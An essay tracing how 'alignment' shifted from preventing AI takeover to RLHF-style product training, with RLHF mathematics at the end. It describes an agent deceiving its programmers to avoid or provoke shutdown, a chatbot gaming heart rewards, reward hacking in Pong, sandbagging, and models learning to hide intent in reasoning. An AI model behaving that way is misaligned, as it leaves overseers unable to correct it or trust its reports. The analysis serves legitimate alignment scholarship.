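# How alignment ideas changed meaning as mainstream machine learning adopted them

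## The original ideas and what counts as drift

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The name came into use in the 2010s among a small group of researchers who feared that a very capable AI might escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Some of them proposed or took up techniques they hoped would help, including learning from human feedback, interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) and debate between AI systems. All three are now ordinary parts of machine learning, and much of the work done under their names has nothing to do with catastrophe.

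Two papers use "alignment" in very different senses. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They worried about a machine that could deceive the people running it. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, described aligning the company's chatbot to its users by training it to write replies that people would mark with a heart emoji. In a live test, the most strongly trained version drew 28% more hearts than the ordinary one.

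Drift here means that a term or method keeps its name while people change the problem they use it to address, or what they count as success. Dilution is drift so extensive that most work under the name no longer addresses the original problem. Two papers aren't enough to establish either, because the Meta paper might be an outlier or might belong to a tradition whose members never shared the 2014 worry. Distinguishing these possibilities from drift requires knowing what that worry was.

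### The argument the early researchers started from

Very few people worked on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) before about 2017. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), almost all the work in 2014 took place at two institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Fallenstein worked, and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The two institutes spent $1.75 million that year. In 2016 spending came to about $6.6 million across more than 50 organisations, but the research groups were still tiny. MIRI, the largest, had seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind's group had the equivalent of three or four full-time staff. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early review by staff at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient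 Giving), observed that mainstream computer scientists had paid the danger limited attention.

The argument that motivated this group begins with Soares and Fallenstein's point that an agent can meet almost any goal better with more resources, and that there is no reason to expect a machine to hold back out of fairness or compassion. Now suppose an agent maximises some quantity U, and its programmers realise that they wanted a slightly different quantity, U*. A future in which the agent switches to U* is worse as measured by U, so the agent has an incentive to prevent the switch. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) stressed in *Corrigibility* that this holds even if the agent fully understands what its programmers meant. They called a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite this incentive.

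Soares and colleagues showed that an off switch is harder to design than it sounds, because the agent may gain by preventing or provoking its use. Suppose an agent gets its ordinary reward if nobody presses the button, and a reward c for shutting down if somebody does. In an invented example, the task is worth 10 and the chance of a press is one half, but the agent can cut that chance to one in ten by deceiving the programmers, which lowers the task's value to 9. If c is 0, honesty is worth 5 on average and deception 8.1 (nine tenths of 9), so an agent that maximises its expected score will deceive. If c is 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15 on average, but giving up 1 on the task to make a press nine-tenths likely is worth 18.9. The agent then gains by provoking its own shutdown, perhaps by doing something alarming.

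When c equals the task's value of 10, both incentives disappear. But Soares and colleagues wanted more, including an agent that would pass the same obedience on to any successor it built. They left the problem open, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) found that researchers had made little progress on it in the following decade.

Open Philanthropy's staff, though sympathetic, called the argument highly speculative. Losing control in this way seems to require a system that has very broad abilities and chooses actions by predicting and scoring their consequences. A narrower AI that analysed scientific papers and suggested experiments might change the world without raising this problem. Soares and colleagues also granted that programmers could simply stop and modify the systems of 2015. The problem they describe arises only once a system is capable enough to consider interfering with its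 own off switch.

### What each idea was for

Alignment, in this first sense, meant building a system that has no reason to fight its operators, because it either has the right goals or helps people correct them. The other ideas dealt with obstacles to building such a system.

People can't write down most of what they want as a formula, and learning from human feedback offered a way to train machines without one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long, trained a network to predict their choices, and used its predictions as the reward. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. They wrote that communicating people's real objectives to machines would be a significant step towards answering the concerns about misalignment.

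Debate was meant for work that is too complicated for a person to judge directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Interpretability addresses a different worry, that good behaviour in tests may not last. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains that two networks can do equally well on their training data while computing their answers differently, and so can behave differently in new situations. Someone who could understand the computation might catch the difference before it showed in behaviour.

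"AI safety" was the umbrella term. When AI Impacts counted the field's money in 2017, it included only organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines and left out near-term AI policy.

### Four questions to ask of any piece of work

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, observe that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word owes an account of what has to match and what it has to match. They also separate the uses of the word by the threat behind each. Adding the method gives four questions, which can be put to feedback, interpretability and debate as well:

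- Danger: what harm do the researchers hope to reduce?
- Object: what are they working on? It might be a future superintelligent agent, a present-day language model, or a product together with the people who use it.
- Method: what do they actually do?
- Success: what result would satisfy them?

An idea has drifted if it keeps its name but the danger it addresses, the object it applies to, or its standard of success changes. A new method alone doesn't count as drift, since we hope a field will find better tools over time than the ones it started with, which in MIRI's 2014 agenda were largely decision theory and mathematical logic.

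It can be hard to tell whether the object of study has changed. Researchers who fear an AI takeover have no superhuman system to experiment on, as Jha and colleagues note, so they study stand-ins, such as the apparent preferences of current models. The object has changed if the aim is to improve the current model itself, but not really if that model stands in for a future one. The same experiment could serve either aim, and sometimes the only way to tell which is from what the researchers say would count as success.

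### Kinds of drift, and one thing that only looks like drift

A term's meaning narrows when people keep using it for one part of the original problem. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) teaches alignment mainly as two kinds of further training. One uses examples of instructions carried out properly. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to score well on a learned predictor of human preferences. The book does acknowledge, in the chapter's closing summary, that the term covers more than this.

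A term's meaning widens when people apply it to new problems as well as the original one. Jha and colleagues describe critics who call a recommender system misaligned because it polarises or addicts its users, even though it maximises clicks exactly as its designers wished. Polarisation and addiction are real harms, but they are quite different from a machine resisting correction.

Substitution goes further, because the new aim replaces the old one. In *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system at ByteDance that suggests opening questions to chatbot users who haven't typed anything yet. They use "preference alignment" to train it towards lists of questions that score well on variety and on the predicted chance that the user will engage. The training objective doesn't address any danger. In live tests, click-through rose by about 9.4% and users'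 active days by about 0.2%.

Sometimes two separate research traditions share a name. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they were not the first to train agents on human judgements, citing experiments that go back to 2009. An agent that learns from a trainer's ratings is useful whether or not anyone expects superintelligence. Researchers in the older line never set out to prevent an AI takeover, so they and their successors had no such aim to lose. An idea is diluted only if people who held the original aim dropped it, or if newcomers took the idea from them without the aim. Even if few papers on human feedback mention catastrophe today, that doesn't show dilution unless one also checks where the researchers got the method.

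### The Meta chatbot, worked through

| | Soares and Fallenstein | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | A superintelligent system deceives its operators and resists correction | A chatbot reflects the tastes of trained annotators instead of its users' |
| Object | A future smarter-than-human agent | The replies of a chatbot already in use |
| Method | Mathematical theory of reasoning, goals and corrigibility | A learned predictor of heart reactions, added to rewards for helpfulness and safety |
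| Success | Well-founded theoretical confidence that the system is aligned | More hearts in a live test, without large losses in helpfulness or safety |

The danger, the object and what counts as success all differ, so this is drift, and it looks like substitution. But Han and colleagues present their method as a successor to RLHF and also trace it to recommender systems, which have long learned from clicks and likes, so part of the change comes from two traditions meeting.

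The outcome of the experiment is closer to the founding argument than the table suggests. Users give hearts to roughly one message in a thousand, often when ending a conversation warmly. The most strongly trained version learned this pattern. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it repeatedly said goodbye to people who had not asked to leave. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Soares and Fallenstein feared that a system with a slightly wrong goal would satisfy it literally and resist correction. This system satisfied its goal literally but did not resist correction. A version with a third of the weight on hearts gained 9.7% more of them without the repeated goodbyes.

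One could object that 2014 is an arbitrary place to start, since Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues credit the mathematician Norbert Wiener with stating the alignment problem in 1960. He warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Read loosely, that warning covers the Meta chatbot well. But Wiener was writing about "a mechanical agency with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", and Meta's engineers could interfere whenever they liked. The founding argument depends on that condition, and the loose reading leaves it out.

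### Why drift might matter, and why it might not

The main objection to drift is that it can falsely reassure people. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that when developers call a model aligned, they mean that it seems aligned to them, and that they have no convincing proof. Soares and Fallenstein had ruled out this standard, saying it was not enough for a system to seem to meet the challenge. Someone who has the older meaning in mind may take the newer claim to mean that the model has been tested for alignment in that sense, when it has not.

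The ambiguity can also misdirect money. The British government's Alignment Project has £15 million, several times what the whole field spent in 2014. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) mentions this sum alongside a description of current value alignment as fine-tuning towards outputs that people judge acceptable. A budget labelled "alignment" could pay for that work or for work on preventing AI takeover, and the two can conflict, though this doesn't mean any of the money is misspent. Jha and colleagues give the example of hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with confidence. Reducing them helps users, but someone worried about takeover may not welcome it without further safeguards, because it may also make a dangerous system more competent. They add that the European Union's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent without separating these meanings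 in its discussion of audits, so an auditor could check for demographic bias when the concern was a model that copies itself, or the reverse.

But words change meaning in every science. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and keeping the name after physicists split the atom did no harm. Specialists can usually tell from context which meaning a colleague intends, or they switch to a narrower term, as the people still working on corrigibility have done.

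The comparison with "atom" holds only if nobody outside the field makes decisions based on the old meaning, and regulators and funders might do so with "alignment". Krueger's more serious point is that the confusions he lists, such as treating a model's good behaviour as proof of its trustworthiness, all make the situation look better than it is, so they don't cancel out. He argues from how the word works rather than from a survey of what people believe when they hear it, so how many people it misleads is an open question.

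## How alignment went from preventing AI takeover to doing what users ask

Between 2014 and 2022, the definition of an aligned AI narrowed from one that serves all sentient beings to one that serves the person typing a request. Researchers who feared an AI takeover made most of the changes, each a small rewording, and the danger they had in mind stayed much the same until the last change.

### From sentient beings to operators

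MIRI released Soares and Fallenstein's technical research agenda on 23 December 2014 (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). The agenda set three challenges: to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its programmers give it, to specify beneficial goals formally, and to make sure the agent cooperates while the programmers correct their mistakes. In the revised agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein wrote in a footnote that "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" might be a more careful wording, because they did not want to benefit humans at the expense of animals or of any sentient machines that people might build. By this standard, a machine that faithfully served a cruel owner would not be aligned.

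The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, was already using the word in 2014, when he warned that a system's objective "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race" (quoted in Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, 2016). In a short 2015 essay for Edge, he distinguished being better at making decisions from making better decisions. A machine could maximise its objective superbly and still do something that any ordinary person would call stupid, if the objective left out most of what people value. He thought this might even end the human species if the machines were more capable than we are. Household robots and self-driving cars would also need to share many human values, which he called a "much more immediate reason" to study value alignment. In one of his examples, a robot watches its owner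 make coffee in the morning and learns that the owner wants coffee, without coming to want any itself.

An everyday sense of alignment was there almost from the start. In lecture slides, Russell wrote that even "subintelligent systems" need value alignment when they operate among people. But he thought a coffee-fetching robot and a superintelligence posed the same problem with different stakes, and he set a high standard for solving it. He wanted machines "provably aligned" with human values, a phrase he was asked to explain in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

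In *AI alignment* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave the word its widest definition, as the whole research topic of building advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world". He compared the task to pointing a rocket, and he counted debates about how rapidly an AI might gain in ability as part of the topic. He warned that "advanced" and "good" were placeholders for ideas still under debate. The page dates from March 2015, but he revised it as late as January 2017, so it is hard to tell when this definition first appeared. Jha and colleagues date the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016.

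Yudkowsky was more specific when he explained the subject to outsiders. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford in May 2016, Yudkowsky (2016) concentrated on the goals of very capable agents. His main example, in the transcript published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, was a robot whose utility function (the score it tries to maximise) is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. A capable enough robot never stops pouring, because more water always slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full. The workshop floods, which matters a great deal to the people in it but doesn't affect the robot's score. He said that people are doing alignment theory once they ask how to fix this mismatch in a way that won't break again later.

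Two months after the talk, Taylor and colleagues put the problem in terms that machine-learning researchers would recognise. They asked how to keep a learning system's behaviour "aligned with the interests of the operators", a smaller group than humanity or sentient beings. For example, a team that asks a system for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease might approve of renting computers to search efficiently through possible remedies, but might disapprove of building robotic laboratories everywhere and badly damaging the biosphere. The wording had moved towards operators, but the standard of success had not dropped. Taylor and colleagues said that solutions must still work on systems far more capable than those of 2016. They considered a method unsatisfactory if it depended on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. They had in mind guarantees such as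 a system making no significant mistakes at all after a certain period.

### Christiano's definition and the quarrel over it

Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 backflip experiment, was the first to deliberately narrow the meaning of alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) called an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Suppose an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges. Christiano would call this AI aligned because it was trying to help. Teaching it more about the operator's taste in fruit would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

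The definition leaves out a lot that the 2014 agenda and Yudkowsky's page had covered. It excludes working out which goals are good, except insofar as the AI has to work out what its operator wants. It also excludes locking an AI in a secure box, because this copes with bad motives without preventing them. Christiano admitted that the definition was "extremely imprecise" and that nobody knew quite how to apply words like "trying" to a machine.

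He had previously written about "AI control", and switched to "alignment" in 2017 after Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested it. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defended the new definition, arguing that it isolates the urgent part of the problem. An AI that is trying to help will sometimes make mistakes, but these are much less likely to cause human extinction than a hostile goal is.

Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these discussions, objected to the new definition in the comments under Christiano's post. He argued that MIRI had used the word more broadly, so anyone who heard that alignment was the most urgent problem might not know which problem the speaker meant. His more serious objection was that the definition moved important problems from "alignment" to "competence", which suggested that they mattered less. An AI that sincerely wants to help could still give people so much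 power so quickly that their moral judgement can't keep up, invent entertainments they can't resist, or produce moral arguments that are persuasive but wrong. Dai regarded these problems as potentially catastrophic.

Christiano conceded that he shouldn't have used a definition to suggest which research deserved priority. But he thought Yudkowsky's broad definition was much worse. Almost everyone in AI believes their work helps produce good outcomes, so by that definition almost everyone works on alignment. Better forecasting and most of AI ethics would count. He said that people who define the word that way can't complain about linguistic drift when it comes to mean anything at all.

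This is a good reply to anyone who claims to own the word, but a weaker one to complaints about what happened to the work. Some years later Christiano added that "alignment" had never simply meant preventing AI from killing everyone, and he is right about the definitions. Soares and Fallenstein wrote about beneficial goals, Russell about human values, and Taylor and colleagues about operators' interests. But all of them, like Christiano, wrote about systems capable enough to do enormous damage if their goals were wrong, and wanted methods that would still work for those systems. On the podcast AXRP in December 2021, Christiano illustrated misalignment with an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. By then the definitions had changed several times, but there had been very little drift in the danger researchers had in mind or in their standard of success.

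The disagreement was never settled. In *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, Carroll (2018) found no single accepted definition, though Christiano's had gained some traction. Christiano later called his version "intent alignment", which let people discuss the narrow problem without using the whole field's name for it.

### "Not aligned with their users"

In 2022 OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper, which described training its language model GPT-3 further on human judgements so that it would follow instructions. The paper noted that language models can produce text that is untruthful, toxic or simply unhelpful, and added, in a sentence that Jha and colleagues quote, "In other words, these models are not aligned with their users." Christiano and Jan Leike, who had worked together on the backflip, were both among its authors. Their involvement bears on whether the change was drift,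 because the word had not been picked up here by outsiders from an unrelated tradition.

Getting models to do what users ask was connected to the older problem. David Krueger explains the connection in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* with a prompt that lists the names of fruits in English and French and breaks off after "Apple". GPT-3 would continue with "Pomme", so it could evidently translate. But it had learned only to predict text, and wouldn't reliably translate when someone asked it to. It had the ability but lacked the disposition to use it on request, which is close to the distinction between ability and motive that Christiano had drawn in 2018. Christiano later said that he would count training a model to follow instructions it already understands as alignment, and teaching it to understand them as an improvement in capabilities.

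The InstructGPT sentence doesn't distinguish between a model that lacks knowledge and one that isn't trying to do what the user wants. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney". The model may never have learned the right answer, or it may be able to answer "Canberra" on an exam but say "Sydney" here because the user seems to expect it. Only the second model has an alignment problem in Christiano's sense, but both give the same untruthful answer. When people judge alignment by whether outputs are true, polite and helpful, a model that has only learned more facts can look better aligned.

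Krueger says alignment used to mean getting a model to *want* to do what we want, and now means getting it to *do* what we want. A model could do what we want for reasons we wouldn't like, such as to avoid being retrained, and a model that wants to help may fail because it doesn't know how. He dates the change to the arrival of language models such as GPT-3, when a problem most AI researchers had dismissed became a practical obstacle to selling a product.

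The replacement term, "intent alignment", has also changed meaning. Krueger uses it to mean that the AI behaves as intended, and contrasts it with "value alignment", in which the AI acts in accordance with a person's values. Christiano's definition concerns the AI's own intent, whereas Krueger's concerns the intent of whoever gives the instructions. A model that obeys for bad reasons would therefore be intent-aligned by Krueger's definition but not by Christiano's.

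Krueger's contrast with value alignment is still useful. A translation app can translate when asked without sharing our view of the good life. An agent that acts unprompted and guesses what we would want next has to get much more right, and if we give it enough power, we may be unable to take that power back. Krueger says it is an open question how closely such an agent's values would need to match ours, and we can learn little about the answer from success with the app.

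### Three ideals under one name

By 2024, people were calling at least six separate problems "the alignment problem", including avoiding takeover, making AI's reasoning intelligible, and protecting human agency. Grietzer (2024) listed them in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, a post based partly on Jha's writings. He described a recurring quarrel in which mainstream researchers call gradual gains in reliability "alignment work", and people worried about takeover reject it as capabilities research under a safer-sounding name. He thought each side should state how it believes reliability affects the risk of takeover.

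Two years later, Jha and colleagues reduced the list to three ideals, which differ in what should be aligned and what it should match.

| Ideal | What is aligned | To what | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure locally | The developers' intentions | A model ignores an instruction or invents a fact |
| Social judiciousness | AI in realistic use, along with its social setting | An outside moral or social standard | A recommender system polarises its users |
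| Takeover avoidance | What a future, very capable AI is optimising for | Targets that don't lead to takeover | An AI hides its real objective until nobody can stop it |

The InstructGPT sentence belongs in the first row. Jha and colleagues treat it as a special case of task reliability, since the standard is whether the model's visible behaviour is what users or developers want. The meaning of "alignment" widened most in the second row, which now includes "thick", "decolonial" and "socioaffective" alignment, all concerned with how AI affects people and institutions. A system can satisfy its designers completely and still fail in this second sense, for example when a company chose all of a chatbot's values and nobody else had a say.

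Jha and colleagues argue that people who prefer one ideal to another aren't simply expressing different values. They reason that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must find it implausible. That inference seems a little too strong. Someone might think takeover fairly likely and still work on discrimination, because they see no useful way to reduce the larger risk or because they think people already being harmed have a stronger claim to help. But much of the argument over the word "alignment" does involve disagreement about how likely takeover is, and agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle that.

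### When one repair damages another

Jha and colleagues mainly argue that these ideals can conflict, so that progress on one sets back another. For example, a model that invents fewer facts may also understand its own situation better, including when someone is testing it. If its goals are bad, that understanding helps it to scheme against its overseers or to "sandbag", which means deliberately performing badly on an evaluation. The underlying idea goes back to the founders. A research project on value alignment listed by the Future of Life Institute starts from the observation that better decision-making may make outcomes worse when the objective is wrong.

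This is fairly thin evidence of a conflict. Jha and colleagues propose a mechanism but haven't measured it, and they leave the effect of hallucination fixes on the capacity for scheming as a question for future experiments. Their argument also applies to much more than hallucinations. If greater accuracy is dangerous because it makes a system more competent, then so is nearly every other improvement. Someone worried about takeover might accept that conclusion, but then the conflict is with progress in capabilities as a whole and has little to do with hallucinations. The example does show that calling such work "alignment" doesn't make it safe by the standards of the people who introduced the term.

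Jha and colleagues make a stronger case about visible reasoning. Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a running text of intermediate steps, before they answer. Developers might train a model so that this text never offends users or looks suspicious. That is an improvement in terms of task reliability, but the training may remove only the signs of bad behaviour and leave the behaviour in place. They cite work that OpenAI published in March 2025 on detecting misbehaviour in reasoning models, which warned that this kind of training can cause a model "to hide its intent". The harm here comes from rewarding the appearance that overseers use as evidence, not from making the model more competent in general. The same training therefore improves the product and makes it harder to check.

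Flattery is a third case. A model that agrees with everything can encourage a user's delusions, and one remedy is to give it better access to facts and let it push back. That may make the model more aware of its own situation, as fixing hallucinations may. It also gives the developer more power to overrule what users believe, which worries people who fear that AI will slowly concentrate power in a few companies. But a model trained never to judge its users would leave their delusions unchallenged.

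Jha and colleagues consider the objection that such conflicts are rare and that the ideals mostly support each other in practice, and they give some evidence for it. Filtering harmful material out of a model's training data can serve both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness without necessarily making the model much less useful. Independent testing could catch both models with hidden backdoors and models that are merely unreliable. Jha and colleagues answer that "testing" covers very different activities, so a regulator might order the wrong kind, as in the mix-up between bias and self-copying.

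But this answer shows only that the ideals compete for auditors' time, not that testing for bias makes self-copying more likely. Conflicts over auditors' time are milder than the conflict over visible reasoning, and better planning could resolve many of them. Jha and colleagues also say, fairly, that anyone who believes in broad convergence should argue for it, but their own claim needs measurements just as much. For now, the convergence objection seems right about a fair number of interventions, perhaps most. It fails where developers train directly on the outward signs of good behaviour, because avoiding takeover depends on those signs remaining informative. Preference training, which rewards a model for answers that people like, may have the same problem.

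### Current usage, and whether the word is empty

Conferences now use "alignment" for all three ideals at once. Language Log's *Alignment* reproduces the call for papers for a special track on AI alignment at AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of a major AI conference. Its topics include modelling a diverse set of human preferences, supervising increasingly capable systems, defending models against malicious users, and controlling systems that surpass human intelligence. The list also covers governance and involving affected communities in choosing an AI's values. The takeover problem is therefore still part of the mainstream field, as one topic among many. A paper on superintelligence and a paper on community participation would go to the same track, even though judging them takes different expertise. Jha and colleagues recommend that conferences separate the subfields and assign reviewers accordingly.

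Documents from AI companies show a similar mixture. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper treated alignment as a matter of task reliability, while Anthropic's November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5 discusses at some length whether a model might deliberately underperform on evaluations. The AI Act's phrase "alignment with human intent" seems closer to Christiano's usage than to the social ideal, but it doesn't specify whose intent counts, and a developer, a user and the public may intend different things. The word has also had other meanings in machine learning. Schwerzmann's anatomy of alignment in language models begins with a technical sense from sequence modelling that has nothing to do with ethics.

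*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares the word "alignment" to what political theorists call an empty signifier. Ernesto Laclau, who developed the idea, argued that a word like "justice" can unite groups with different demands because it has no settled meaning. He also described floating signifiers, which rival groups try to define in different ways. Kirk and colleagues mainly want people to specify what they mean by alignment, rather than to stop using the word. They propose asking which dimensions of a model's behaviour a piece of work treats as important, then how those dimensions are defined and by whom.

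*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values. The papers rely heavily on preferences instead, which risks reducing a complicated moral idea to a choice between two options. If a team trains a model to be "helpful" by asking contractors which of two answers they prefer, the contractors and the people who wrote their instructions have defined "helpful", whether or not the team's paper mentions it.

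The analysis fits some uses better than others. "Helpful" and "harmless" mean very little until somebody specifies them, whereas people who disagree about nearly everything else can recognise a description of an AI takeover. Christiano's definition is vague about "trying", but it isn't empty because it plainly excludes some things, including honest mistakes and secure boxes. "Floating" seems to describe the word "alignment" as a whole better than "empty" does, since each group in the table has a fairly definite meaning and wants it to prevail. Some of the emptiness was also deliberate, since Yudkowsky's definition used placeholders for terms such as "good", which others could be expected to fill in.

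### Whether every confusion reassures

If all five confusions on Krueger's list make the situation look better than it is, then the changes in meaning have tended to be reassuring, and clearing up the language would mostly make the situation look worse.

His strongest example concerns assurance, the problem of telling whether a system is trustworthy. Developers train a model by rewarding the behavior they want, not by writing down its goals. They can't easily inspect which goals it has learned, so a model might be aligned without anyone being able to show it, or might appear aligned when it isn't. Mistaking apparent alignment for proven alignment, or assuming that today's methods will work on superintelligence, seems unlikely to make anyone too worried. A smarter system may be better at fooling its overseers, and if AI systems design their successors, the successors may work quite differently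 from anything people have tested.

The other three don't point so clearly in one direction. Krueger objects to calling models "aligned" as though alignment were all or nothing, when every model misbehaves sometimes. Companies make this mistake when they call a model "aligned" because it usually behaves well, which is too reassuring, and critics make it when they take one bad answer as proof that a model is "misaligned".

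People who confuse intent alignment with value alignment may be reassured by an obedient tool, taking it as evidence that they could safely hand over power to an autonomous agent. They may also make the opposite mistake and assume that a modest assistant needs perfect values, which makes the problem seem harder than it is. Grietzer describes a view, once common among alignment researchers at Berkeley, that a safe AI has to learn a complete account of human values. He points out that people can be considerate towards their friends without fully knowing what those friends care about.

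The last confusion Krueger describes is treating technical alignment as all that is needed to prevent disaster. People who do this overlook real dangers, such as an AI that faithfully serves a group planning a coup or a company that cares only about profit. They can also dismiss containing or closely monitoring a misaligned system as pointless, because if alignment in Christiano's sense were all that mattered, failing to achieve it would seem to make catastrophe certain.

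Since 2022 people have called models misaligned for being rude, unhelpful or wrong. A reader who knows the word from the 2014 agenda may mistake reports of a "misaligned" chatbot for evidence that machines are beginning to resist control, when the model has only made something up.

So Krueger's claim holds for what developers say about their own models, but not for the word in general. Calling a model "aligned" tends to reassure people too much, but calling one "misaligned" can also frighten them too much. These errors may not be equally harmful. Someone who panics over a rude chatbot may support a needless delay or an unnecessary rule, which people can later reverse, but those who trust a powerful agent because its developer called it aligned may not get the chance to reconsider. How much weight to give that difference depends on how plausible one finds a takeover, which people can't settle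 by defining alignment.

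## How learning from human feedback became standard product training

In early 2023, Paul Christiano explained that he had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from 2017 to 2020 to make harder alignment schemes possible. He never expected RLHF to solve the alignment problem. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to act in ways they judged to be good. But he expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because people would eventually be unable to tell whether an action was good, and a system might turn on its overseers too quickly for them to respond.

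The remedies he had in mind also relied on expensive human judgements. In amplification, people use AI assistants to break a hard question into parts they can judge, and debate was a related idea. Both required a practical way to train a model on a modest number of judgements. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought even that was impractical, so they took no interest in what might go wrong with it later. RLHF was meant to remove this first obstacle.

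RLHF is an unusual case of drift in meaning because its developers expected others to replace or extend the simple version. The version they handed over was a cheap and effective way to make raters like a model's answers more.

### From a backflip to summaries

The 2017 experiments aimed largely to reduce the human labour needed for training. An agent learning by trial and error may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone can watch. Christiano and colleagues trained a network to judge the agent's behaviour in place of a person, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. Teaching an agent to do a backflip took 900 human comparisons. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that about 5,000 comparisons cost $36 in labour at the American minimum wage, while computing cost $25.

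When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. The network had learned only part of what people wanted, and the agent maximised that part. Collecting feedback throughout training helped to prevent this.

Christiano hoped to repeat the experiment with language models by the middle of 2018, but it took until 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Contractors picked the best of four ways to continue a passage, and about 5,000 of these judgements were enough to teach GPT-2 to write more cheerfully or more vividly. People preferred the retrained model's writing to the original's at least 86% of the time.

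Ziegler and colleagues gave two reasons for their work. It would improve capabilities by correcting mistakes that ordinary training could not, and it was a step towards schemes such as amplification and debate, in which people and models have to discuss complicated things in words. The commercial use of RLHF was therefore not a complete surprise to its developers.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) then collected nearly 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times as large but trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The researchers said they were motivated partly by longer-term concerns about misalignment, and that they particularly wanted to extend the method to tasks where people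 can't easily evaluate the output. An inaccurate summary does little harm, and anyone can catch it by reading the original post, but the researchers expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous.

Christiano, who led the team by then, thought the method looked ready for production. Some team members began applying it to OpenAI's products and eventually formed a separate team. Others continued the original research programme, starting on tasks where people need help from AI to judge the answer.

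### The mathematics of a preference

RLHF for language models usually starts with a model that has already learned from examples of good answers. Suppose it writes two answers to a prompt *x*, and a rater prefers one of them. Call the preferred answer *y_w*, for winner, and the other *y_l*, for loser. A second network, the reward model, gives each answer a score *r*. The difference between the scores predicts the rater's choice:

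P(*y_w* preferred) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y_w*) − *r*(*x*, *y_l*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952, uses the scores of two answers to predict the probability that a person will prefer the first. It works much like Elo ratings in chess. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If the first answer scores 1 higher, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

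To train the reward model, developers adjust it to reduce this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y_w*) − *r*(*x*, *y_l*))

When the reward model scores one answer 1 point higher than another, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the other. If 73% of raters pick the higher-scoring answer, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is about 1, so the reward model learns how often people prefer one answer to the other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. For a gap of 1, that assumption lowers the predicted chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring answer from 0.73 to 0.71, and it keeps that chance below 0.95 however large the gap.

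Next, developers train the language model itself, written π, to maximise:

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward for π's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)) over the answers π writes. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as π favours answers that π₀ would rarely have written. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a model that Ziegler and colleagues rewarded for positive sentiment degenerated into strings such as "easily easily easily".

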